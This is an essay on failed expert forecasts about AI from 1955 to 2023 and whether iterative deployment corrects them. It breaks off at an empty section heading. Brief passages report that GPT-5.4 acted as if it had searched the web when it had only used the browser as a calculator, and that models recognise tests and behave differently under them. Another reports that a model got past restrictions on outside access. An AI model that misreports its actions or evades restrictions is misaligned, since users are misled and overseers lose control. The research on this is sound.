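# Failed expert forecasts about AI, and whether early deployment corrects them

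## The claim and the terms needed to test it

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds machines to do work that people do with their minds. Forecasts about it are as old as the field. The mathematician Alan Turing made one in 1950, and since then computer scientists, philosophers, journalists and company heads have declared human-level AI to be impossible, imminent or almost anything in between. Human-level AI means a machine that can do roughly the whole range of intellectual work that people do, though authors draw the line in different places. Armstrong and Sotala (2012) used a collection of 257 such forecasts in *How We're Predicting AI* and called them "as confident as they are diverse". Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI, and the experts' dates were often fifty years apart.

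Governments and companies base plans on such forecasts, so the errors matter. One proposed remedy is iterative deployment, in which a developer releases a series of systems and uses what it learns from each to plan the next release. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI commits to "learning from iterative deployment rather than just theoretical principles". The argument that this practice corrects bad forecasts has five premises.

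1. Experts' confident forecasts about AI have often failed.
2. A main cause is that feedback is scarce and late. (Feedback is information about an outcome that reaches the person who made the forecast or the system.)
3. Real use gives feedback that theory and pre-deployment tests do not.
4. The feedback arrives while the error can still be put right.
5. The people concerned then change their views and plans.

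Therefore early, stepwise deployment corrects such errors.

The conclusion needs all five premises. If forecasters err mainly because bold promises attract money and attention, more feedback would not remove the cause of their errors, and the second premise would fail even if the first were true. The third premise compares real use with other tests, so showing that real use is informative is not enough to establish it, because a cheaper and safer test might have given the same information. The last two premises concern timing and human conduct, which no experiment on an AI system alone can settle. Someone can also accept the conclusion that deployment corrects errors and still think the correction is not worth the harm done along the way.

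### Four kinds of forecast

The phrase "such errors" in the conclusion is unclear, because people forecast quite different things about AI. Here, a forecast is a statement about what AI will do, or what will follow from it, that later events can show to be right or wrong. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014) similarly count every falsifiable statement about future AI as a prediction. A resolved forecast is one whose outcome people now know.

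Some forecasts concern ability, such as the forecast that a computer will one day beat the best human chess player. Others concern timing. In their 1995 textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig extended a chart of chess programs' ratings and correctly predicted that this would happen in 1997 (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020, *Forecasting AI Progress*). Forecasts of consequences concern the effects of using AI. In 1994, for example, Robin Hanson claimed that a human-level AI that was easy to copy and cheap to run would cause mass unemployment. Forecasts of behaviour concern how a given system will act once people use it. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) estimated how often OpenAI's GPT-5.4 would use its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The predicted rate was 1.7 cases per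 100,000 conversations, and the observed rate was 35.2.

Armstrong and his co-authors classify AI predictions differently. They put ability and timing in one class, and add classes for conditional scenarios, for plans ("AI can be built by scanning a human brain") and for general claims about the subject. Separating ability from timing is more useful here because releasing a system can show within days what it can do, but not when a much stronger one will arrive.

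These kinds of forecast also fail in different ways. An undated promise of an ability can never fail, because its supporters can always wait longer, whereas an undated denial ("no machine will ever do this") can fail on any day. Until human-level AI exists, events can show that a date forecast for it was too early but never that it was too late. Of the 95 dated forecasts that Armstrong and Sotala examined in 2012, 15 had already failed, all because they were too optimistic. That count doesn't show that experts err only towards optimism, since forecasts that were too pessimistic could not yet have failed.

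Vague targets also make forecasts harder to test. Gruetzemacher and colleagues observe that past forecasters most often predicted machine intelligence in general, or "high-level machine intelligence", for which no agreed measure exists. Chess had a rating scale that everyone accepted, which may partly explain why the chess forecast worked. To compare the 95 dated forecasts, Armstrong had to reduce each to a single year. He took the midpoint where the forecaster gave a range and used his own judgement on phrases such as "within thirty years". Some of the apparent error or disagreement in such data may come from forecasters meaning different things.

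The best-known failed forecasts behind the first two premises were wrong about timing, while releasing a system gives the most direct feedback about its behaviour. A developer who learns from users that its chatbot invents legal citations has corrected a forecast of behaviour, but may be no better at predicting when human-level AI will arrive. The argument works only if deployment corrects the same errors that the first premise describes.

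### Overconfidence, calibration and the Brier score

Overconfidence means being more certain of one's forecasts than their success rate justifies. The reference entry *Overconfidence* distinguishes it from optimism. A sceptic who is certain that no machine will write a passable novel in his lifetime may be as overconfident as an enthusiast who expects one next year.

Psychologists use the word "overconfidence" in three senses: thinking yourself better than you are, thinking yourself better than other people, and being too sure that you know the truth. The third, called overprecision, is the one that matters for forecasts. According to Moore and Healy's *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, researchers usually measure it by asking a question with a numerical answer, such as the length of the Nile, and having people give a range that they are 90% sure contains the answer. The ranges contain the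 right answer less than half the time.

A single miss does not prove overconfidence unless the forecaster claimed complete certainty. A forecaster who gives an event a 90% chance also gives a 10% chance that it won't happen. Over ten independent forecasts at 90%, a forecaster whose probabilities are accurate has a 65% chance of missing at least once, but only about a 1.3% chance of missing four or more times. Forecasts about AI are often not independent, because one mistaken assumption (that computing power is all that is missing, say) can make many of them wrong. Ten failures may then be little more evidence of overconfidence than one.

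Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the forecast events happen. Of all the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives 70%, about 70% occur. The usual score for probability forecasts comes from Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a measure that would not tempt a forecaster to state something other than what he believed. Take the stated probability p, and let x be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The Brier score is the average of (p − x)² over all the forecasts. Lower is better: 0 is perfect, and 1 is the score of someone who was always certain and always wrong. (Brier's own version adds up the squared gaps for both outcomes, rain and no rain, so it runs from 0 to 2 and gives figures twice as large.)

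If someone makes ten forecasts at 90% and six come true, we can compare their score with what the same ten forecasts would have earned at 60%.

| Stated probability | Squared gap for each of the 6 that came true | Squared gap for each of the 4 that failed | Average over all 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.33 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.24 |

The bolder forecaster does better on every success but loses far more on every failure. Squaring the gap rewards forecasters for stating the probability they believe. If an event has probability q, a forecaster who states p can expect a score of (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is smallest when p equals q. If the gaps were not squared, the best policy would be to claim 0% or 100% every time. Brier wrote that under his rule, a forecaster who does that without the skill to justify it "is fooling nobody but himself".

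A calibrated forecaster may still know very little. In *The Brier score and its decomposition*, Kolassa explains how the score splits into a penalty for miscalibration, a credit for telling likely events from unlikely ones, and a part that depends only on how hard the events were to predict. In the example, difficulty accounts for 0.24 in both rows, and miscalibration adds 0.09 in the 90% row. Neither row earns credit for telling events apart, because the forecaster gave every event the same probability. A forecaster who had put 90% on the six events that happened and 10% on the four that didn't would have scored 0.01.

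For the same reason, a forecast's score should be compared with that of another forecast. Williams and colleagues, who used a different scoring rule, compared their forecasts for GPT-5.4 with the simple assumption that each kind of misbehaviour would be as common as in the previous model. Their method was more accurate in 11 of 20 categories and no better on average, though it did better where the rates had changed substantially.

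Even professional forecasters can be very overconfident. The Irish Times (2024) reported on a study of 16,559 economic forecasts made since 1968, in which the experts had 53% confidence in their accuracy but were right 23% of the time. When they were completely certain, they were right about two times in three. These forecasters received regular feedback, which counts against the second premise, because they should have done much better if lack of feedback were the only problem. An analysis of the same long-running survey on Liberty Street Economics, the blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, found that the forecasters' stated uncertainty was on average in line with the size of their errors up to a year ahead, but not beyond that. The delay before feedback may therefore matter more than the amount of feedback, and most dated forecasts of human-level AI look much further ahead than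 a year. Armstrong and Sotala add that most AI experts get no feedback at all on such forecasts.

Many forecasts about AI come without a probability, so nobody can compute a Brier score for them. Disagreement between experts still allows a rougher check. If one expert is sure that a milestone will arrive in 2030 and another is sure that the same milestone will arrive in 2080, we can tell before either date that at least one of them is overconfident.

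### The stages of deployment

Deployment means putting a system to real use, and it comes in degrees. Each wider release exposes more people to the system and can reveal more about it. The third and fourth premises are therefore in tension, because the release that reveals the most is also the one whose mistakes are hardest to undo.

A pre-deployment test is any check that someone makes on a system before people use it for real work. It should expose only the testers to the system. Such a test can prove that an ability is present. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) notes that a system that completes a task can do at least that much. A failed attempt proves less, because a better prompt or tool might have worked. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar* (2024) warns that test results do not guarantee the same behaviour in real-world conditions,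 nor predict what will happen after someone modifies the model. The simplest reason behaviour may differ in use, which Chan gives in *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, is that users make a far wider range of requests than a laboratory can.

A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 sort records of its own work into tests and ordinary use. It labelled at least 98.9% of the records from every type of traditional test as tests, compared with about 5% of real conversations. Their alternative is to take real conversations with an earlier model, have the new model write the next reply, and count the misbehaviour. For kinds of misbehaviour whose frequency changed by half or more, this correctly predicted the direction of change 84% of the time. The method makes the third premise's distinction between testing and deployment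 less clear, because it is a pre-deployment test that, in its most accurate form, uses material only an earlier deployment could supply. A defender of the premise has to explain what the next release would add to a simulation built from the last one.

Internal use exposes the developer's own staff and systems to the model. Staff use it for real work that can last for days, so the developer sees behavior that short tests miss, although its employees are hardly typical users. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of one model revealed failures that existing tests had missed. The company paused access, built new tests and safeguards based on those failures, and then restored limited access. By OpenAI's own account, then, this is a small-scale example of the argument's third and fourth premises. OpenAI also recorded a model getting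 past restrictions meant to block outside access, so "internal" describes the intended users, not everyone the system might affect.

In a limited release, the developer gives chosen outsiders, such as trusted customers or researchers, access to the system, often with restrictions on what it may do. They use it for purposes the staff did not think of, but they cannot match the volume of use after a full release. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, note that a model may give safe answers throughout a small trial and still reveal dangerous information among billions of requests. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a sample of 1 million has less than a 10% chance of containing one, while a billion conversations would contain about a hundred. Small tests can still help developers anticipate such failures. Jones and colleagues estimated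 how likely each test query was to draw out a harmful response, found that the highest of these probabilities rose predictably with the number of queries, and used the pattern to forecast failures at up to a thousand times the volume they had tested.

General release makes the system available to the public, including people who mean harm. Rare failures then occur many times, and effects that can't be seen in any single conversation appear, such as a change in whom firms hire. Most forecasts of consequences cannot be checked before then. After release, a developer can still withdraw or change a service that runs on its own computers, but it cannot recall a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) once it has published them and others have copied them.

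## Early forecasts that machines would soon match people, 1955 to 1990

People who argue that experts' confident forecasts about AI have often failed usually start with a few statements attributed to founders of the field and dated between 1955 and 1970. Some of these are quoted without their context, and the supposed author of at least one may never have said it. Muehlhauser (2016) checked many of the original sources in a study of old AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation. He dates the peak of inflated hopes for AI to 1956–1973, but thinks that people commonly exaggerate how bold some of the best-known forecasts of those years were.

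### Dartmouth and Simon's ten-year predictions

The field took its name from a workshop at Dartmouth College in the summer of 1956. John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester of IBM and Claude Shannon of Bell Laboratories requested funding for ten men for two months in *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (1955). They conjectured that people could in principle describe "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence" so precisely that a machine could simulate it. They wanted machines to use language, form abstractions, solve problems that only people could then solve, and improve themselves. They thought a carefully chosen group could make "a significant advance" on one or more of these problems in one summer.

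The Dartmouth proposal forecasts a "significant advance" in one summer but gives no date for human-level AI, so it can't count as a failed forecast of human-level AI. "Significant advance" is vague enough that the organisers could have claimed success, but McCarthy did not. Muehlhauser quotes him saying in 2006 that the workshop fell short of his expectations because "AI is harder than we thought". Armstrong and colleagues call the proposal's predictions very wrong, but think it would have looked like the most reliable estimate available in 1955, because the organisers had long experience with computers and the theory behind them, split the problem into parts, and knew that trying every possible answer was inefficient.

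Their judgement about hardware looks worse. They granted that the computers of the day might be too slow and too small for many higher functions of the brain, but held that the main obstacle was people's inability to write programs that made full use of the machines. The IBM 701, which Rochester designed, had 73,728 bits of memory, about nine kilobytes. Armstrong and colleagues point out that anyone who thought such a machine could be intelligent was assuming that most of the brain's processing is wasted.

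Herbert Simon was bolder in his banquet address to a meeting of operations researchers (specialists in the mathematics of planning and logistics) in Pittsburgh on 14 November 1957. Simon and Newell published the address as joint work in *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958). In the extracts in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020), Simon tells his audience that machines "that think, that learn, and that create" already exist. He described a program that learned to tell the letter O from the letter A, another that found proofs of mathematical theorems, and a computer that composed music. He warned that successful programs of this kind were "still very few", then made four predictions for the next ten years.

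| Simon's prediction for 1967 | Result |
|---|---|
| A computer will "be the world's chess champion, unless the rules bar it from competition" | Failed; IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 |
| A computer will "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem" | Failed |
| A computer will "write music that will be accepted by critics as possessing considerable aesthetic value" | Unclear |
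| Most theories in psychology will be computer programs, or qualitative statements about programs | Failed |

The chess forecast came true after forty years instead of ten. Muehlhauser reports that some early researchers expected a program that mastered chess to contain the core of human intelligence, but Deep Blue could only play chess. Simon had written a proof-finding program with Newell and J. C. Shaw, but by 1967 no program had discovered a new theorem that mathematicians thought important, and most psychologists had not begun to state their theories as programs.

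The music prediction is harder to score, partly because the ILLIAC computer at the University of Illinois was already composing in 1957, and a "competent judge" had told Simon that the result was aesthetically interesting. Simon also didn't say how many critics would have to agree or how much value counted as "considerable", so both an admirer and a sceptic could claim to be right.

Three of the four predictions failed, and nobody can settle whether the other came true. All four assumed that the new problem-solving programs would keep improving quickly, so the three failures are closer to one mistake than to three. The most sweeping forecast in the talk was that machines would handle the whole range of problems to which people had applied their minds. It had no deadline, only the phrase "a visible future".

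### Twenty years, a generation, 1978

In 1960 Simon predicted that machines would "be capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do", a line critics have quoted ever since. Muehlhauser quoted the surrounding passage, which is about comparative advantage, the economic principle that two parties gain when each specialises in what it does relatively best, even if one of them is better at everything. Simon expected people to keep their greatest comparative advantage in work in rough and irregular surroundings (he mentions operating earth-moving equipment), in some kinds of problem solving, and in face-to-face service. He expected people to be only "somewhat less involved" in an organisation's day-to-day work.

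Muehlhauser concludes that Simon may not have been talking about human-level AI. The passage does show that Simon did not predict the end of human work. It does less to defend his twenty-year forecast, because comparative advantage can leave people with jobs even when machines can do all of them. Simon applied the twenty years to what machines could do "technologically" and treated the surviving jobs as a matter of economics. On that reading, his forecast of ability had failed by 1980, but his much more cautious forecast of consequences has held up far better.

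Minsky became more confident during the 1960s. In 1961 he said that "within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence". By 1967 he was convinced that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm" and the problem of creating AI would be "substantially solved". If a generation is 25 to 30 years, the deadline fell between 1992 and 1997, when computers still could not hold an ordinary conversation or reliably name the objects in a photograph. The 1967 prediction is the clearest failure among the founders' forecasts, because Minsky wrote it himself, gave it a rough date and claimed to be sure.

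I. J. Good, a British mathematician and codebreaker, made a series of forecasts, and Muehlhauser's quotations from them show how the date moved.

| Year of forecast | What Good expected | When |
|---|---|---|
| 1959 | "A really useful artificial brain" | 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1½ (about 1972 to 1989) |
| 1962 | A machine that designs better machines and sets off an explosive growth of science | 1978 |
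| 1965 | An "ultraintelligent machine", far better than the cleverest person at every intellectual activity | "More probable than not" by the end of the century |
| 1970 | The same | 1994, give or take 10 years |

In 1962, Good thought the hard part was building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He expected a machine with a baby's intelligence to cost many times more, and a "baby Newton" only slightly more than that. By 1970, he had pushed his forecast date back by sixteen years.

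Unlike Simon and Minsky, Good usually said how unsure he was, which makes his forecasts easier to judge fairly. The 1965 forecast claimed only a better than even chance, so its failure shows little. The 1959 guess applied only if someone built the machine within a hundred years, which he thought likely. His two ranges, one about 17 years wide and the other 20, are more informative because both ended with no such machine in existence. He never gave probabilities for them, but the misses resemble the overprecision that psychologists find when they ask people for ranges.

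The most extravagant forecast of the period appeared in Life magazine in November 1970, in an article by Brad Darrach about Shakey, a mobile robot at the Stanford Research Institute. Darrach quoted Minsky as saying that "in from three to eight years" there would be a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being. Minsky denied saying this, wrote a long rebuttal, and in a later interview called the quotation "made up".

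Muehlhauser gives good reasons to distrust Darrach. Bert Raphael, a researcher who had spent a lot of time with Darrach, said that many of the article's quotations were imaginary or completely out of context. Darrach claimed that a robot like Shakey could explore the moon for months without instructions from Earth, but one historian wrote that Shakey could barely get down a straight corridor. He also misspelt the robot's name throughout and called Alan Turing "Ronald". These errors don't prove what Minsky said in conversation, but they are reason enough to leave the quotation out of any count of his failed forecasts. Armstrong and colleagues still cite Darrach's article as their example of a claim that AI was imminent.

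Minsky later recalled that around 1970 he agreed with McCarthy that an intelligent system would take between four and four hundred years. The earliest record Muehlhauser could find of Minsky endorsing that range dates from 1981. McCarthy's early views are also uncertain. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that McCarthy had founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 to build a fully intelligent machine in a decade. By 1972 McCarthy held that nobody knew how long it would take, because some fundamental discoveries were still missing.

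### The poll of 1972

The earliest known survey of expert opinion on the question dates from 1972. Michie (1973), in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, reported it in the journal Nature. The respondents were 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or close to the field, and they estimated how long it would take to build computers with intelligence at adult human level. In Muehlhauser's summary, 27% said 20 years or less, 32% said 20 to 50 years and 42% said more than 50. (Rounding accounts for the extra point.)

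The poll's numbers are slightly uncertain. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) lists 1 for ten years, 17 for twenty, 19 for fifty and 25 for more than fifty. It labels these figures as percentages, but they add up to 62, so they are probably numbers of people. The shares would then be 29% for twenty years or less, 31% for fifty and 40% for more than fifty. The poll's wording leaves a larger doubt about what people meant by "20". In *Michie Survey*, AI Impacts interprets the same poll as showing that almost everyone expected human-level systems to take more than twenty years, which would be right only if most of those who chose "20" meant somewhat more than twenty.

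The first group's deadline passed in 1992 and the second group's in 2022, and few people would say that a computer had reached adult human level by either date. So more than half the respondents were too optimistic, while the largest single group was right to expect a wait of more than fifty years. Five years before the survey, Minsky had predicted that it would happen within a generation. Since a generation is longer than twenty years, some of the second group may have agreed with him, but the largest group clearly did not.

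The poll cannot show what the field believed when Simon and Minsky made their forecasts, because by 1972 many researchers had already seen early projects disappoint. Nobody seems to have asked the respondents how confident they were. AI Impacts says it is unclear how the poll worked or even whether Michie ran it. About half of those who answered a question about machines eventually taking over human affairs thought the risk was negligible, and most of the rest thought it was substantial.

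Other researchers asked narrower questions. In *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society*, Firschein, Fischler and colleagues (1973) asked AI experts when prototypes and commercial versions of particular products would appear. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer in several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. The paper itself described machines as "still remote" from human thought.

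The RAND Corporation, a research institute with heavy government funding, had invented the Delphi method, and *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964) published the method's most celebrated early results. *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* (Bauman, 2020) reviewed those forecasts for RAND. The experts had expected the world's population to reach 8 billion by 2100, but it had almost reached that figure by 2020. One panellist had expected armies to control gravity and lift enemy troops off the ground. AI researchers were working at a time when people took very long forecasts seriously, and experts in other fields also got them badly wrong.

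### The verdicts of 1966 and 1973

Governments judged AI before most of the dated forecasts fell due. In 1966 an advisory committee of the US National Academy of Sciences reported on machine translation, which federal agencies had been funding. It found that there had been "no machine translation of general scientific text, and none is in immediate prospect". According to Russell and Norvig's textbook, which Muehlhauser quotes, the US government then cancelled all funding for translation projects. The committee's finding should not have surprised specialists, because Shannon had written in 1963 that computers translated poorly and with frequent errors, and that first-rate translation would require them to have at least some primitive notion of meaning.

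In Britain, the mathematician James Lighthill reviewed the field in 1973 and concluded that its discoveries had fallen well short of what researchers had promised. He divided AI into practical automation, the study of the brain, and a category in between that included building robots. He thought this third category was worthwhile only as far as it connected the other two. McCarthy objected that this division left out the study of intelligent behaviour as a subject of its own, which most AI researchers believed they were doing. He, Michie and the psychologist Richard Gregory debated Lighthill on BBC television. The British government sided with Lighthill and ended support for AI research at all but two universities.

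These reports judged whether the work so far had been worth the money. They did not settle when human-level AI would arrive, and in 1973 the generation Minsky had allowed for his forecast still had about twenty years left. The translation report comes closest to showing whether a forecast was right, because anyone who reads both languages can judge whether a translation is usable.

People who lived through the following years remember them as a time of growth, though many histories call them the first "AI winter", a period when confidence and funding collapsed. Muehlhauser notes that Nils Nilsson, an AI researcher who wrote a history of the field, calls 1975 to 1985 its "boomtimes". The computer designer Danny Hillis remembered the AI laboratory at MIT as in "explosive growth" in 1974, and thought the problems began to look harder only a few years later. Funding did fall sharply in some places,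 such as British universities. Research on neural networks (programs loosely modelled on nerve cells) lost nearly all its funding after Minsky and Seymour Papert proved in 1969 that simple versions had severe limits.

### Expert systems and the second winter

Expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists to one narrow problem, brought large sums of money back to AI. The first commercial success was R1, which helped the Digital Equipment Corporation configure customers' orders for computers. By 1986 it was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year. DuPont had 100 such systems in use by 1988 and 500 more in development. In 1981 Japan announced its Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers, and the United States and Britain responded with programmes of their own. Russell and Norvig estimate that the industry grew from a few million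 dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988.

Muehlhauser thinks the promises made during this boom were mostly commercial and narrow, although he calls the evidence mixed. Others often count the boom as a second round of forecasts that machines would soon match people. The collection of published forecasts that Muehlhauser examined has only three individual forecasts of human-level AI from 1971 to 1992. Moravec made two and the AI scientist David Waltz made the third, and both reasoned from trends in computing power, which had little to do with expert systems. A 1982 article in Fortune magazine opened by comparing real machine intelligence to the Industrial Revolution, but most of it described how hard it was to make even simple programs work. A 1984 Fortune article reported that Minsky and Roger Schank, an AI researcher at Yale, thought the new systems relied largely on twenty-year-old programming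 techniques.

Some of the promises were still too large. The 1984 article mentions plans to pool the knowledge of medical specialists in a program that would diagnose better than any doctor, and says that such things were "almost certainly" years away. Forecasts like this, about what a product will do, can fail within a few years, before anyone has to decide what human-level intelligence means.

Researchers saw the danger of a collapse while money for AI was still coming in. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) is the transcript of a 1984 conference panel on whether expectations had risen too high. Drew McDermott of Yale introduced the panel with a worst case for the next five years, in which the US military's Strategic Computing Initiative would collapse, Japan's project would achieve nothing, the start-ups would fail and nobody would be able to get money for AI.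 He said some people called this the "AI Winter", but he did not think it, or even a milder version, was likely.

Schank was more pessimistic. Ten years earlier, a colleague had told him he was promising too much, and he had answered that he could do it all in ten years. "It's been ten years," he told the audience. "I haven't done them." He now thought even fifty years might not be enough. He worried that large companies were staffing new AI groups with people who had little training in the subject, and that the companies' presidents would complain to the Defense Department when the results disappointed.

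The rest of the panel mostly disagreed with him. Ron Ohlander, who spoke for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, expected many failures and a shake-out among companies, but thought government funding would hold steady or grow. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University, who had worked on R1, argued that disappointed customers would learn what the technology could do and not abandon it. An audience member then asked which expert systems other than R1 had succeeded in the past five years, and said he couldn't see any.

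Much of the worst case then happened. According to the Wikipedia article *AI winter*, the market for Lisp machines (specialised computers for AI's main programming language) collapsed in 1987, the Strategic Computing Initiative cancelled new spending on AI in 1988, and the Fifth Generation project's original goals quietly disappeared during the 1990s. So the best-known warning in the field's history came with a reassurance that proved wrong. The article attributes the warning to Schank and Minsky, but the transcript does not list Minsky among the speakers.

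### What a list of famous failures leaves out

Simon, Minsky and Good are famous for these forecasts partly because most of their colleagues made none. Muehlhauser found that the vast majority of early AI publications do not mention how fast their authors expected the field to approach human-level intelligence. Researchers who expected slow progress may have had less reason to write about it. Nobody can calculate a failure rate from a list of failed forecasts without knowing how many forecasts experts made and what the researchers who published none expected.

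Some experts did put their doubts on record. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus is the best-remembered critic, but Shannon, who had signed the Dartmouth proposal, also had doubts. In 1961 he argued that recognising patterns and translating languages might need a type of computer that did not yet exist. In 1963 he wrote that machines cleverer than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came. The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider reported an Air Force study group's estimate that machines alone would not do much thinking of military significance before 1980. He expected people and computers to work as partners for perhaps 15 years before that point, but added that the 15 "may be 10 or 500".

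The optimists did not persuade everyone either. At a panel discussion in 1961, Minsky said that an IBM 704 with more memory might conceivably be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas, though he doubted it. A 2015 smartphone is about 2.9 million times as fast as the 704. He also offered to bet that the 704 could eventually read handwriting faster than people can. John Pierce, who directed research at Bell Laboratories and said he was no expert on computers, replied, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?"

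A systematic search for forecasts should be less biased than memory, but it still finds only what people published. Staff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI, searched online for the forecasts that Armstrong and his co-authors analysed. Muehlhauser sorted 65 individual forecasts from a version of the same collection. About 70% came from three sources: five from the earliest AI scientists before 1971, 18 from a close circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and 23 from a single series of interviews in 2011 and 2012. One of the futurists, Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founded MIRI, and most of the interviews appeared on a website that MIRI had created. Searchers from other communities, such as machine learning, might have found quite different forecasts.

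The best-known pattern in the data, found by Armstrong and colleagues, is that over a third of the dated forecasts put AI 15 to 25 years ahead, whatever year they were made. Simon's twenty years fits that pattern, as do three of Good's four forecasts. The largest group in the 1972 poll chose more than fifty years, which does not fit. Armstrong and colleagues cite that poll as the only evidence that experts who volunteer forecasts differ from the rest of their field. Their collection is also incomplete. Muehlhauser came across several missing forecasts in his own reading and expected that a longer search would find many more.

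## Forecasts that put AI abilities too far off

In 1965 Paul Armer of the RAND Corporation hired the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus to spend the summer reviewing AI research. Armer expected an impartial critic, but Dreyfus's report, *Alchemy and AI*, compared the field to attempts to turn other metals into gold. Dreyfus correctly argued that predictions like Simon's would not come true, but his forecast that AI would soon reach limits it could not pass has been much less accurate.

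Dreyfus's main argument, which he developed in later books, was about skill. Someone who recognises a face or drives to work sizes up the situation using a background of experience that he could never fully write down, rather than searching through possibilities or applying rules. The AI programs of the 1960s applied explicit rules to symbols, so Dreyfus expected them to manage well-defined problems and fail at most of what people do. His argument holds up well as an account of those methods, and by the 1980s some researchers in robotics and neural networks had accepted parts of it. But it is a poor guide to what machines will do with other methods, such as neural networks, which learn from examples and so do not need anyone to write the background down.

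The dispute over chess shows how hard it can be to say what a sceptic forecast. Dreyfus pointed out that no computer could yet play decent chess, and he enjoyed reporting that a ten-year-old had beaten the leading program. Seymour Papert of MIT then arranged for him to play Richard Greenblatt's program Mac Hack, and Dreyfus lost. When people mocked him, he complained in print that he had never said a computer would never play chess. That seems to be true, since his remark was about the programs of 1965. But his doubts had also suggested that good chess needed a kind of insight that programs lacked, and he was wrong about that, since Deep Blue beat Kasparov largely by searching through moves very fast. Simon was also wrong, though his mistake was about when a computer would win.

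Go then replaced chess as the standard example of a game too hard for computers, because a player has many more moves to choose from at each turn. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the New York Times that a computer might need a hundred years to beat people at Go. Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of the strongest Go programs, reluctantly guessed ten years when Wired asked him in 2014. DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in March 2016, less than two years after Coulom's guess. Like the famous forecasts of the 1950s and 1960s, these two are weak evidence of what most experts expected.

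### The milestones of 2016

It is better to ask many experts the same questions in advance and keep all the answers. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a survey that did this in May and June 2016. The survey went to 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading conferences on machine learning (the branch of AI in which programs learn from data), and 352 replied. For each of 32 tasks, between 24 and 52 people estimated when it would become feasible.

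AlphaGo had already beaten Lee Sedol, so the Go question was about when a program would meet a harder standard, beating the best players after practising on no more games than they had. Lee had probably played about 50,000 games, while AlphaGo had probably played a hundred million against itself.

Levermore (2023), for AI Impacts, and the blogger Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, later graded the forecasts. The table gives two versions of the date by which the researchers thought success had an even chance, and Alexander's verdict as of 2023.

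| Task | Date from combined answers | Date from the direct question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write readable Python code for a simple algorithm | 2024 | 2026 | Met in 2021 |
| Write a school history essay that would get a high grade | 2026 | 2023 | Met in 2023 |
| Beat the best Go players after a human amount of practice | 2034 | About 2025 | Not met by 2023 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a mathematics contest for undergraduates | 2050 | 2051 | Not met by 2023 |
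| Routinely prove new theorems that top journals would publish | 2059 | 2066 | Not met by 2023 |

The dates differ because the survey used two kinds of question. Some people gave the year by which a task had an even chance of being feasible, and the "direct question" column shows their median answer. Others gave the chance that it would be feasible within ten, twenty-five or fifty years. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged over both kinds. For essays, the experts' forecast was exactly right by one figure and about three years too late by the other. Only the coding task clearly became feasible earlier than forecast by both figures.

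Alexander found that six milestones had arrived earlier than the median forecast and six later, so the panel showed no overall tendency to predict dates that were too early or too late. Levermore estimated that the experts had expected about nine milestones by February 2023 and judged that ten had happened. Their Brier score was 0.21, and it would have been worse if they had multiplied or divided every predicted wait by 1.5. AI had progressed faster than they expected in writing and coding, and more slowly in games and robotics.

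A score of 0.21 is less impressive than it sounds, because someone who knew only that ten of the 32 milestones would happen, and not which ones, could have given each a 31% chance and also scored 0.21. The experts did know something about which would come first, because their score worsened to 0.31 when Levermore randomly shuffled their forecasts among the tasks. He also rounded most of their probabilities down, which counted against them.

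Graders also disagree about whether AI has met some of the milestones. In February 2023, Levermore did not think AI could yet write the high-grade essay, but later that year Alexander thought it could. *Atari early* counts the milestone on Atari video games as met years ahead of the forecast, but Alexander still listed it as open.

Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022 with the same wording, and this time the forecast dates look far too late. Alexander counted nine milestones that came earlier than the median forecast and none that came later. Some had already happened when the researchers answered. For instance, the panel expected a program to beat champion poker players in 2027, but one had done so in 2019. OpenAI released ChatGPT three months after the survey closed, and the judges ruled that it met five more milestones, which the panel had expected to take four to ten years.

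The count of nine early milestones and no late ones exaggerates the failure a little, because the panel's earliest median date was 2024 and so no milestone could be late in 2023. The stronger evidence is that the panel had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of arriving by the time they did. If the panel's 32 forecasts had been well calibrated, we would expect about three such surprises, or fewer.

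### Mathematics from 2021 to 2025

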